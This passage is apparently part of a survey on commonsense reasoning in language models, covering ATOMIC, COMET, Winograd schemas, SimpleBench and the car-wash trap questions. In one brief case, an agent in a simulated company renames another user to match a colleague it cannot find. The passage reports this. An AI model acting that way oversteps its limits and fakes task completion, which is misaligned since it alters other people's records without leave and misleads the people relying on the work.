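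For this reason, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to write down obvious inferences for *ATOMIC*. The researchers took about 24,000 everyday events from stories, books and other sources. For an event such as "X makes Y's coffee", they asked what X needed to do first, how Y would feel, and what X would probably want to do next. The workers answered in ordinary words that X needed to put coffee in the filter, Y would be grateful, and X would want to add cream and sugar. Their answers to nine types of question yielded 877,000 inferences. Other workers judged about 86% of a sample to be valid.

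Most of these inferences are defaults that can fail, for example if Y hates coffee. The 24,000 events also cover only a small fraction of what can happen in a day.

COMET, a program from 2019, was an attempt to go beyond the list. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, started with GPT, an early language model from OpenAI that had already learned to predict the text of a large number of books. They then trained it on ATOMIC. Given an event s and a type of question r, the network had to produce the worker's answer o, one word at a time. Training adjusted the network's connections to reduce

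−Σ log P(oₜ | s, r, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

The sum is small when the network gives a high probability to each word of the answer, given the event, the question and the words before it.

Human judges accepted 77.5% of COMET's first-choice answers about new events, compared with 86% of the answers in ATOMIC itself. An identical network trained on ATOMIC but not on books did worse than COMET. When each network gave ten answers per question, judges accepted 56% of COMET's and 50% of the other's. On an automatic measure of overlap with the workers' answers, COMET scored 12.7 when trained on only a tenth of ATOMIC, close to the 13.2 that the network without books scored with all of it. So COMET had learned something useful for commonsense inference from the books, even though they left so much unstated. Text rarely states that people breathe, but it often mentions someone who is out of breath, or who holds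 her breath to hide.

Two years later, crowd workers were hardly needed. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT, a few examples of events and inferences in the style of ATOMIC and had it continue the list. It produced 165,000 events and 6.5 million inferences for about $6,000, or a tenth of a cent per inference. Human-written inferences had cost about six cents each. By Liu's totals, an assertion in Cyc had cost nearly seven dollars, although many of Cyc's assertions are general rules that support far more conclusions than a single inference about an everyday event.

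GPT-3 also produced a fair amount of nonsense. People no longer wrote the inferences, but West and his colleagues still had them judge a sample, and trained a second network on those judgements to filter out the bad inferences. After filtering, the machine-written collection was more accurate than the human-written one, as well as larger and more varied. A network trained on this collection gave better commonsense answers than GPT-3, though it was a hundredth the size.

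### The argument for keeping knowledge in words

Yejin Choi, who worked on all three projects, turned this experience into a general argument in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (Choi 2022). The paper discusses the psychologist Roger Shepard's drawing of two monsters running through a tunnel. The monsters' faces are identical, but viewers infer at once that one is chasing the other, that the pursuer is hostile and that the one in front is afraid. They infer these emotions from what they know about chases, and would revise them if they heard that the monsters were practising a dance.

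Choi draws several conclusions from such cases. The number of possible inferences is unlimited, so no fixed list of labels can cover them, but ordinary language can express any of them. People don't reach these inferences by listing the alternatives and rejecting them; it doesn't occur to anyone, for example, that the monsters might be standing on one foot. People also acquire much of their knowledge through language, even though it is ambiguous. A system that keeps its knowledge in words can learn from the same books people read and use what it learns without translating it into another notation.

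She also objects that a logic built to reach only true conclusions will rarely reach useful ones. This is a fair criticism of classical logic, but Reiter and McCarthy designed their systems to draw conclusions that might be wrong. Their systems are open to her other objection, that formal logic "almost always assumes that some oracle will provide" the concepts and the rules, when no such oracle exists. Adding probabilities to a small set of hand-written rules doesn't make the set any larger. Cyc was the most determined attempt to supply the missing concepts and rules, and its record after nearly four decades supports her point.

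Choi took her example of coverage from a critic, Gary Marcus, who had complained that language models could not predict what happens when someone stacks kindling and logs and then drops some matches. ATOMIC contains no such event, but COMET inferred that the person wanted to start a fire and had first needed to get a lighter. Choi counts both inferences as correct. The first is good, but the second fits this case less well because, although people typically need a lighter to start a fire, someone with matches doesn't.

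### How a language model reverses a conclusion

COMET still had a separate stage of training for common sense. The large language models that followed mostly did not need one. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probability of a longer continuation x₁ … xₙ after a text c is a product:

P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

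Training runs the model on an enormous amount of text and adjusts its connections to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers.

Nearly all of these models are transformers, as GPT was. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer compares the list at the current position with those at all earlier positions, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from the earlier positions in proportion to the weights. After the last layer, the model turns the result into probabilities for the next token. A word from much earlier in the text can therefore affect the prediction directly.

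This removed a limitation that Davis and Marcus had illustrated in 2015. Google Translate correctly translated "The electrician is working" into German, but when they inserted "that came to fix the telephone" after "electrician", the German meant that the electrician was functioning properly. The program had relied on which words commonly occur close together, and the inserted clause put "electrician" too far from "working".

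Default reasoning needs no extra machinery in such a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives these probabilities to the answer "yes":

| Text so far | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird. Can Tweety fly? | 95% |
| Tweety is a bird. Tweety is a penguin. Can Tweety fly? | 2% |
| Tweety is a bird. Tweety is a penguin. Tweety is wearing a working jet pack. Can Tweety fly? | 85% |

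Each row is a separate calculation from a different text, so there is no earlier conclusion to delete, as with Cheeseman's conditional probabilities. The more specific fact prevails because people who write about penguins seldom describe them as flying. Nobody wrote an exception for penguins into a rule about birds, set priorities, or added a new aspect of abnormality for jet packs. Nobody had to choose variables or estimate their probabilities either.

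These are, however, probabilities of texts, not of events. For any one text, the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. No such rule links the answers to "Can Tweety fly?" and "Is Tweety flightless?", because the questions are different texts, so a model could answer "yes" to both. A language model may also change its answer when someone merely rephrases a premise or reorders the facts, which System P forbids. In 2022 Choi listed consistency among the open problems.

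The method also doesn't guarantee that a model will obey a stated rule. Suppose the text says that in a certain story penguins fly and all other birds do not. Reiter's logic would apply these rules exactly as written. A language model processes them as more text, and its answer also depends on everything it has learned about real penguins. Writers who state such a rule usually keep to it, so training favours following it, as does later training on instructions. But no step in the calculation checks that the answer follows from the rule.

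A low probability is also ambiguous. The description of an event may be improbable because the event cannot happen, because it seldom happens, or because it happens so often that nobody mentions it. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones, a distinction that matters for planning.

### The five obstacles of 2015

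When Davis and Marcus surveyed the field, NELL was among the best examples of learning from text, but they thought such methods were unlikely to be enough. They named five obstacles that any approach would have to overcome, and language models have handled some better than others.

Researchers had barely begun to analyse some subjects, such as everyday biology and social institutions. This matters much less when training a language model, which requires no theory of the subject. Models now answer ordinary questions about catching a cold or returning a coat to a shop. But the theories are still missing, so there is no formal standard for checking a model's advice about colds.

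Apparently simple situations can also be logically complicated. In the film *The Godfather*, the producer Woltz finds the severed head of his horse in his bed. Viewers understand that Hagen, who arranged this, expected Woltz to realise both who was responsible and that Hagen could as easily have him killed. Davis and Marcus wrote that nobody knew, even in principle, how to represent many relations of this kind in a computer. A language model can explain the scene although nobody has solved that problem. But many people have written about this scene, so a new one would be a better test.

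Plausible reasoning includes arguments from typical cases, similar cases, unreliable reports and the absence of information, and separate theories of these forms did not fit together. A language model uses the same procedure for all of them, so nobody has to combine the theories. The disadvantage is that the procedure does not show which kind of argument produced an answer, so a guess from a similar case looks the same as a conclusion from a firm rule.

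Rare cases, like the cockroach in the robot waiter's wine glass, were another obstacle. In June 2015 Google found no page containing "moldy blueberry soda" or "gymnasts writing novels", although anyone can understand both phrases. Davis and Marcus expected programs to progress quickly to a mediocre level on the common cases and then slow down. Language models have largely overcome the problem of rare wording, because they combine what they have learned about the parts. Rare situations are harder, because if the right response depends on a combination of circumstances that few people have described, the training text contains little evidence of what that response is.

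The last obstacle was choosing the right level of abstraction. If you stick a pin into a carrot, the hole is in the carrot and not in the pin. Nobody stores that as a separate fact, but it isn't clear how general the underlying rule should be. It might also cover nails in wood and a finger pushed through a knitted mitten, but it has to treat a pin in water differently, because that hole closes at once. A network can treat carrots like wood without treating water the same way, and it doesn't need a single rule to do so. Davis and Marcus had anticipated this reply, noting that a system that reasons from examples still needs to determine which features make two cases alike. Networks learn these features from data, so programmers don't have to choose them, but they also have no rule to correct when the network generalises too far.

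### Errors that keep changing

At the end of 2024, Davis and Marcus accepted in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that newer models no longer made the mistakes they had found in GPT-3, but they had found others. In Davis's experiments, one of OpenAI's models gave answers implying that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth, and it confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing. "Any one example can be fixed," Davis and Marcus wrote, but new ones kept turning up because nobody had found a robust solution.

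They also cited a test in which language models acted as employees of a simulated company. The best model completed 24% of 175 tasks. That figure is badly out of date, since by late 2026 agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One agent's mistake is better evidence for Davis and Marcus. When it could not find the person it needed to ask on the company's chat system, it gave another user that person's name. The agent was technically capable, but it failed to take account of a fact no employee would need to be told, that renaming one colleague does not turn them into another.

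A list of errors, however, shows only that a model is unreliable, not how unreliable it is, and people also get questions about pendulums wrong. If every corrected mistake counts for nothing because another will follow, no improvement could ever count. Settling the matter requires error rates on questions chosen without regard to whether a model had failed them.

Some advocates of learning from data shared the worry. In *Common Sense*, Choi (2023) told a database conference that extremely large models were still brittle and often made nonsensical errors. She recommended adding explicit knowledge and better methods of reasoning, and argued that smaller models with these additions could beat larger ones in some respects. Developers later taught models to reason step by step, but they also kept making them larger.

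### Knowledge without a definition

The disagreement is hard to settle partly because the two sides have not agreed on what common sense is. Brachman and Levesque (2021) complained in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* that AI had never adequately defined it in more than sixty years. They proposed that it is the ability to use ordinary knowledge from experience effectively to pursue ordinary, practical goals.

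On this definition, a store of facts is not common sense, however large. People who tell a friend to use common sense aren't asking for a fact, such as whether a grizzly bear weighs more than a wheelbarrow. Brachman and Levesque described most existing systems as calculators for facts. A user chooses a question and the system draws conclusions, but the system has no use for them because it has no goals. Brachman and Levesque criticized Cyc and the logicists on these grounds, and thought that COMET, too, was just another way to enlarge a knowledge base.

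Brachman and Levesque were more interested in when common sense starts and stops. Much of daily life, such as brushing one's teeth or driving to work, is routine. When something unexpected happens, a person quickly draws on past experience to explain it or choose what to do next, and turns to slower analysis only if that fails. A machine would need to detect when a routine had broken down, find the relevant experience, and recognise when to switch to slower analysis. Brachman and Levesque wanted a new science to study all of this together with learning and the ability to take advice.

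Their criticism about isolated questions has weakened somewhat since 2021. Language models now work as agents that pursue a goal over many steps, run into unexpected obstacles and change their plans. They also take advice in plain English, at least for the length of a conversation, which is close to what McCarthy wanted from his advice taker in 1959. But nobody designed these abilities from an account of common sense. The agent that renamed a colleague noticed that its routine had broken down and quickly improvised a response, as Brachman and Levesque's description requires. It did not recognise that the response was silly, and their definition covers that judgement only with the word "effectively".

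### Pictures, video and robots

Photographs show things that people leave out of text, such as where each object is. But most models that handle images learn from pictures paired with captions, and the people who write captions tend to leave out the same things. Kamath and colleagues examined these omissions. Someone who photographs two pets will write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat left of a dog", because the longer caption suggests that the positions matter. Likewise, people don't add to a caption of a boy throwing a ball that the ball will fall afterwards.

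They searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, for words that express position, number, negation and time. They then checked samples by hand to see how often these words described the picture. Only about 0.1% of captions described a spatial relation and about 0.2% an order in time, while the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%. Models trained on such captions did badly on questions about these concepts, and the open models scored on average 54 percentage points below people.

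More data of the same kind didn't help much. Kamath and colleagues projected that CLIP, a type of model that matches captions to images, would need an unmanageable amount of data or an unmanageably large network to reach human performance. Translating captions from other languages made no difference, so the omissions are not peculiar to English. Better instructions to the caption writers did help. For the same pictures, some existing instructions elicited two to three times as much information about number and position, and training on descriptions written to bring out the unstated facts improved the models. Paying people to state the obvious therefore worked here, as it had for ATOMIC. The result about scale covers only models that match captions to images, so it does not show that text models have the same ceiling. But it suggests that collecting more of what people write is a poor remedy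 when they all omit the same thing.

Video without captions avoids the problem, because a falling ball appears in the recording whether or not anyone remarks on it. The investor Marc Andreessen said that Sora, an OpenAI system that generates video from a description, understood three-dimensional reality and that the fundamental challenge of robotics might be basically solved. Davis and Marcus pointed to Sora's failures in depicting a person blowing out a candle or tearing a sheet of paper in half. They argued that its videos were streams of images that did not divide the scene into objects with lasting properties, and that a robot could not rely on them for planning.

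They were no more hopeful about the physics simulators used in video games. A simulator is useful for predicting what will happen if someone has an accurate physical model and accurate measurements, and if a precise prediction is worth having. But a person who puts a lid on a box of screws knows that the screws will stay inside without knowing where each one lies.

Researchers at Meta used video differently in 2025. Their network, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of a scene. It predicted an abstract summary of those parts rather than their exact pixels, so it could ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. The researchers then trained it further on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Given a picture of the desired result, the system predicted the outcomes of different movements and chose the movement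 that would come closest. It could pick up and place objects in two laboratories from which it had no training data. The small amount of robot data suggests that the system had learned most of what it needed to know about moving objects from watching video.

In the same year the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 on a mixture of robot recordings, images and text from the web. Robots controlled by it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though not always successfully. Putting plates in the sink of an unfamiliar kitchen takes some knowledge of what kitchens are like. These results go beyond Musk's demonstrations of the Optimus robot, in which human operators had apparently supplied most or all of the common sense, according to Davis and Marcus.

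The people who record robot demonstrations choose tasks for the robot to complete, and few would think to show the robot waiter a wine glass that it should refuse because there is a cockroach in it. Robot recordings are also much scarcer than text. In such cases, a robot will probably have to apply what its model has learned from written language to what it sees.

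## Whether language models pass tests of common sense

Error rates on a fixed set of questions are more informative than lists of mistakes if researchers also know how well people do on the same questions. Hector Levesque proposed a test of this kind in 2010. It seemed far beyond the programs of the time, but newer programs could pass it within a decade.

### A test made of pronouns

Levesque named the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", they take it to mean the demonstrators. Only the verb differs, so readers seem to use what they know about why a council would refuse a permit.

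Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell the story from the inside. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern had developed the test with Levesque, and Vid Kocijan later helped to beat it. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that meets six conditions:

- The sentences are identical except for one or two words.
- Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
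- Readers naturally choose a different noun phrase in each sentence.
- The choice does not follow simply from what kind of thing each noun names. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is no good, because pills cannot be pregnant.
- Counting which words occur together does not settle it. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is no good, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.
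- Both sentences sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader would not notice the ambiguity.

The pairing guards against shortcuts. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other. Because the examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, the program will score 50% on average, the same as guessing. So will a program that uses any other rule that ignores the word that changes.

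Good schemas were harder to write than Levesque had expected. Davis wrote most of them, at a steady rate of three an hour. He had to discard "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish" because people talk about foolish mistakes much more often than foolish books. The collection grew to 150 schemas, and researchers usually report scores on a standard set of 273 sentences.

The challenge ran as a contest only once, at a conference in 2016. Six programs entered a qualifying round of 60 ambiguous pronouns, many of them from children's books. The best got 58% right. Most of the others used hand-written knowledge. Their builders had supplied only what the published examples required, so the programs did no better than chance on new ones.

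The missing knowledge was a bigger obstacle than the reasoning. A reasoning program that Sharma described in 2019 solved 84% of the sentences when people analysed them and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when another program did the analysis.

A language model can take the test without any rules. The tester replaces the pronoun with each noun in turn, and the version to which the model assigns the higher probability counts as its answer. A network built for the task in 2018 scored 64%, and OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 71% the next year. In May 2019 Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% by training a model further on similar sentences, and by November another group had reached 90%. People scored 92% on about half of the set. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 88% without any extra training on pronouns.

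### What a pass did not show

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but had failed as a test of common sense. They had wrongly assumed that a machine would have to choose the noun as they believed people do, by drawing on knowledge about permits or suitcases. Machine learning does very well at pronouns, but they saw little evidence that it could do commonsense reasoning consistently well.

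Some of the sentences were easier than intended. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which is easy to interpret because people often talk about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees. Annotators found 37 such sentences among the 273, too few to explain the high scores, because a program that solved those 37 and guessed the rest would get only about 57%. Yanai Elazar and colleagues suggested that lax scoring and the presence of the answers in training text had also raised the scores. When they corrected for all three problems, the scores of the models they examined fell significantly. They did not examine models like GPT-3, which had no special training for the task.

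A broader objection is that a program that passes the test may be unable to use the same knowledge for anything else. The best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small." A person who understands this sentence can also pack a suitcase, follow a film in which someone packs one, or program a robot to load boxes. Resolving the pronoun correctly shows at most that a program can use the knowledge to resolve pronouns. At the time, models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the right explanation for the choice.

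The designers came to value their test less after machines had passed it, but several people had warned them of its weakness years before. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever techniques for this one task "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Machines did pass the test without settling the question of understanding, as he predicted. His prediction was less accurate about the method, since GPT-3 was a general program for predicting text and was not built to resolve pronouns.

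Sakaguchi and colleagues had meanwhile tried to rescue the idea with a larger and harder set, WinoGrande. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 sentences. The researchers then trained many simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of the sentences and discarded those that most of the classifiers got right, which left about 12,000. The best early model scored 79%, but by 2021 another had reached 91%, compared with 94% for people.

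The filter also did some damage, because it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. More than half of the remaining sentences had no twin to guard against shortcuts. Some of the rest were bad questions. In one, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the program has to say whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, which the sentence already states.

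Tang (2026) notes in *BrainBench* that leading models also do nearly as well as people on HellaSwag, in which a program picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, and on most tests like it. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues complain in *INTUIT* that tests of common sense are often large but noisy, because their questions come from crowd workers, web scraping or language models. If some of the official answers are wrong, a model that gains the last few points may only be getting better at reproducing the mistakes.

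### Tests that people were supposed to win

The next step was to look for questions that people find easy and models find hard. Philip, who runs AI Explained, introduced SimpleBench in 2024 as a test on which people could score over 90% and the best models less than 50%. It covers space, time, social situations and trick wording. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and every model answers them five times.

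On SimpleBench, where the human baseline was 83.7%, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17.8%, barely better than guessing. Its successor o1-preview, which reasons step by step before answering, scored 41.7%. By late November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard on the benchmark's website with 76.4%. Doroshenko, who tracks such records in a newsletter, reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable had taken the lead with 81.9%.

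Models have since passed it. By November 2026, SimpleBench's makers had crossed out "Still Surpasses" in their website's heading, "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models", along with the claim that people beat every model. *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the web browser company Tabbit, records the leaderboard on 8 September, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%.

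Tang's BrainBench, from March 2026, has 100 questions, five for each of 20 kinds of mistake. One question is whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider when your internet connection is down. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.3% when allowed to reason at length, while GPT-4o got 39.7%. Opus answered only 74% of the questions correctly on every attempt, so it got some questions right on one attempt and wrong on another. There were three questions that no model ever answered correctly.

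BrainBench's scores for individual categories of question are less reliable. Tang reports asking each question ten times, but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which would mean asking each question three times. The category scores fit three better. With so few answers, one unusual question can change the score for a whole category. This weakens Tang's finding that longer reasoning made models worse in some categories, such as simple physics. Tang also did not formally test people on the questions, so the claim that anyone would answer them correctly in seconds is an assumption.

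### How well people do

SimpleBench shows why that assumption matters. Its creator expected people to score over 90%, but they averaged 83.7%. According to Tabbit, that average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, or 225 answers in all. Chance alone could easily move it by five points in either direction, and the nine people may not have been typical. The leading models have therefore reached the human range, but the baseline is too imprecise to show that they are above it.

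A dispute about reading comprehension involved the same issue. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, reported in 2024 that people understood short English statements much better than language models did. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues gave the same statements to 120 people in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025). In one, Mary kisses Cleo and Alice, and the reader has to say whether, in this context, Mary was kissed. The official answer is no, though many people would expect Cleo or Alice to kiss her back.

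Half of the participants could look back at the statement while answering and got 85% right. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared and got 73% right. GPT-4 scored 81% and o1 scored 100%. Goldberg and her colleagues considered reading without looking back more natural, and concluded that the earlier study had overestimated people. They also judged that the original researchers had marked a quarter of the models' longer answers wrongly or too harshly.

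Comparing people with a language model without letting them reread is a little unfair, because the model has the whole text available when it answers. When people can reread, they beat GPT-4 by four points but do not beat o1, so the conclusion holds for o1 whether or not people can reread.

Prunty and colleagues wrote stories in which a small change reverses what happens next, such as whether somebody drops a glass ornament or puts it down gently. They tested 147 people and four OpenAI models. People did better than the models overall when a story called for one inference, especially about what objects are for and what someone intends. When a story called for two inferences, such as whether the ornament broke and whether its owner would be upset, people got only about half the answers right. GPT-4o did about as well as people on these longer stories. Its scores dropped when the researchers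 added spelling mistakes, but they did not test people on the misspelled stories.

All of these tests have an answer key, but people differ enormously in what they regard as common sense, so an answer that seems obvious to a test's writer may not seem obvious to someone else. One can instead treat a model as a survey respondent and score it by how closely its judgements match those of a large group of people. By this measure, most language models fall below the median person. They are also only moderately good at predicting which statements people will agree about. Smaller models with public weights do surprisingly well compared with the largest commercial ones, so this method does not measure the ability that has raised scores on SimpleBench.

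### The same problem with different numbers

Questions with an undisputed answer can still give misleading results if they were in a model's training data. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used a problem about a girl called Alice, who has some brothers and some sisters. The problem is to work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. Changing the numbers does not make the problem harder.

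GPT-4 was right nearly every time with one pair of numbers and hardly ever with another. Averaged over the different versions of the problem, GPT-4o got 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, and most other models were below 40%. Models that had failed the original problem did well when the researchers kept the same family but asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer, so they did not lack the basic skills.

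Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out the next month and solved it almost perfectly, but did badly on a new version that included both Alice and her brother Bob. The researchers suspected that the published problem was in Claude's training data. To test whether this could explain the result, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its score on the original rose from almost nothing to nearly 100%, but it still failed the version with Bob. Such training could therefore produce the pattern, though the experiment doesn't show that it did so in Claude's case.

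Models that reason step by step did better on versions about friends or colleagues, though many remained erratic. DeepSeek-R1 got 59% on the problem about friends. A smaller model trained on R1's output got 0.3% on the same problem, despite getting 94% on a well-known set of competition mathematics problems. But o1-preview and o3-mini averaged over 70% and varied little when the numbers changed. Their makers do not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot rule out that it included similar problems.

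### Whether to walk to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four told him to walk. A model quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* advised, "Drive only if you're already in the car and it's unsafe to walk."

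The right answer takes four steps:

1. The goal is a clean car.
2. A car wash can clean only a car that is there.
3. The car is at home.
4. Driving moves the car, whereas walking moves only the person.

A conventional planning program that had these facts would recommend driving whether the car wash was 50 metres or 50 kilometres away, because the distance plays no part in the reasoning. McCarthy's traveller of 1959 had a similar problem, and McCarthy wanted to write down facts of this kind, about where things are. But somebody would have to write the second step, and its equivalent for boats, flat tyres and everything else that people take somewhere to have work done on it. A language model needs no such list, but people who write about short distances mostly recommend walking.

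*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of the 53 models tested by the company Opper AI correctly answered every time whether to walk or drive to a car wash. In *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later Opper AI poll of 35 models, 22 recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did well on a version with the distance in yards. It answered Opper AI that the car itself had to get to the car wash, and walking would not get it there.

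Differences in the instructions can decide the result. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a template for structured reasoning. With the template alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When the same template was part of a longer set of instructions like those in commercial products, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one set and 6 of 20 with another. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge, but whether it used that knowledge depended on text unrelated to the question.

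Li and colleagues studied how the distance and the need for the car together affect a model's answer. They tested seven models with public weights, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same question about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its answer about the car wash would not depend on the distance.

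The preference for walking faded with distance in almost the same way for both trips, and the need for the car made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh recommended driving throughout, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. So these models treated the need for the car as one more consideration to weigh against the short distance. This resembles the way a probabilistic program weighs evidence, but it is wrong here because the plan cannot work without the car.

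### Right answers for the wrong reason

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of such traps in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, with 1,145 requests that cannot succeed. In one, somebody wants to use a lighter 50 metres under water, and in another, somebody plans to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best but avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time.

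These figures are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues tried each request on a strong model, rewrote it if the model handled it correctly, and kept versions that caused failures, a method that will always make models look bad. They say they wanted to expose weaknesses.

Models often mentioned the problem but proceeded anyway. GLM-5.1 did so on 44% of the requests. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the obstacle on its own, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. They conclude that models generally have the knowledge but fail to apply it. However, they retested only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so the high score is unsurprising. It does not show that models have the knowledge in cases where they did not mention the problem.

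They also found that prompting the model to check first whether the task was feasible raised its score considerably. But every request in the collection contains a trap, so a model could improve simply by questioning every request more. The car wash question has the same problem. A model may answer "drive" because it has taken the car into account, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to questions like this.

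Li and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations by using pairs of questions. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can leave the car at home, so a model that understood the first question should now say "walk". They built CORE-100, a set of 100 such pairs in which changing a few words reverses the right answer. In one pair, the object to be carried changes from a couch to a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a pair was kept only if at least four agreed on the answer. The researchers fixed the set before showing any of it to a model.

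For each model, they measured how often it chose the option that respects the hidden condition when the condition applied, and how often it still chose that option when the condition did not apply. The difference between the two is 100 points for a perfect reasoner. It is zero for a model that always says "drive", although such a model would get full marks on the original kind of test. These are some of the results, from versions of the models available in July 2026, with the differences calculated before rounding:

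| | Condition applies | Condition does not apply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but in 18% of cases it acted as if there were a condition when there was none. It would have ranked first of the ten models on a test made up only of traps, but it ranked fourth on the pairs. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used the same human judgements to decide which pairs to keep.

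Questions that require bringing an object along remained the hardest. Across all ten models, the average rate of correct choices was 73% when such a condition applied, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time. GPT-5.4 had correctly explained the car wash question to Opper AI, but it made the right choice in only 47% of its attempts at questions of this type. Two of the ten models made hardly any mistakes of this kind.

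Instructions in the prompt helped much less here than they had seemed to in one-sided tests. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved the score, by four points. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first did not help it notice them, and it more often followed conditions that were absent.

The pairs also exposed a problem with the common practice of using language models to mark answers. When told which condition a pair was about, a model marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the cases where the condition did not apply. Without that information, it marked all of them correctly.

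### What could still settle it

Stronger models have removed many of the failures that once looked fundamental. They can resolve the pronouns in Winograd's sentences, and they answered all of the puzzles about who kissed whom. Their SimpleBench scores rose from the level of guessing to the human range in about two years. Most of the models in CORE-100 now notice most hidden conditions. As of July 2026, they still had trouble with objects that must be brought along and tended to respect conditions that did not apply. None of the tests of hidden conditions included Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, the models that lead SimpleBench, so it is not known whether they have the same weaknesses.

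Davis and Marcus expect new failures to replace the old ones, whereas advocates of learning from data expect errors of every kind to become rarer as models improve. Existing tests do not show which view is right, because their questions either are public, and so may have been in the training data, or were chosen because models failed them.

A better test would consist of pairs like those in CORE-100, written after a model's release. One group of people would choose the pairs and another would take the test with the text in front of them. The examiners would keep every pair that people agreed on, whether or not models found it hard. Following Kocijan and colleagues, they would also check each piece of knowledge in several ways, for example in a pronoun, a plan and practical advice. They would then give the next generation of models both the old pairs and newly written ones. If Davis and Marcus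 are right, each generation will do well on the old pairs and about as badly as its predecessor on the new ones. If the advocates of learning from data are right, errors on both sets will fall together.

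## Whether language models reason correctly with exceptions

SimpleBench and BrainBench mostly test whether a model knows how the everyday world works and can use that knowledge. Reasoning with exceptions is a separate ability. The model gets some defaults and exceptions, perhaps about invented animals, and must draw the conclusions they support and withdraw those they no longer support. Knowing facts about penguins, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing this well.

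### What counts as a correct answer

In the late 1980s Lifschitz collected benchmark problems for the non-monotonic logics. Each gives assumptions in plain English and a conclusion that should follow in a good logic. In one of the simplest, blocks A and B are heavy, heavy blocks are normally on the table, and A is not on the table. It should follow that B is on the table. Variants add an irrelevant fact, such as that B is red, or assume only that A may be an exception. Other problems concern inheritance: animals normally don't fly, birds are animals that normally do, and ostriches are birds that normally don't.

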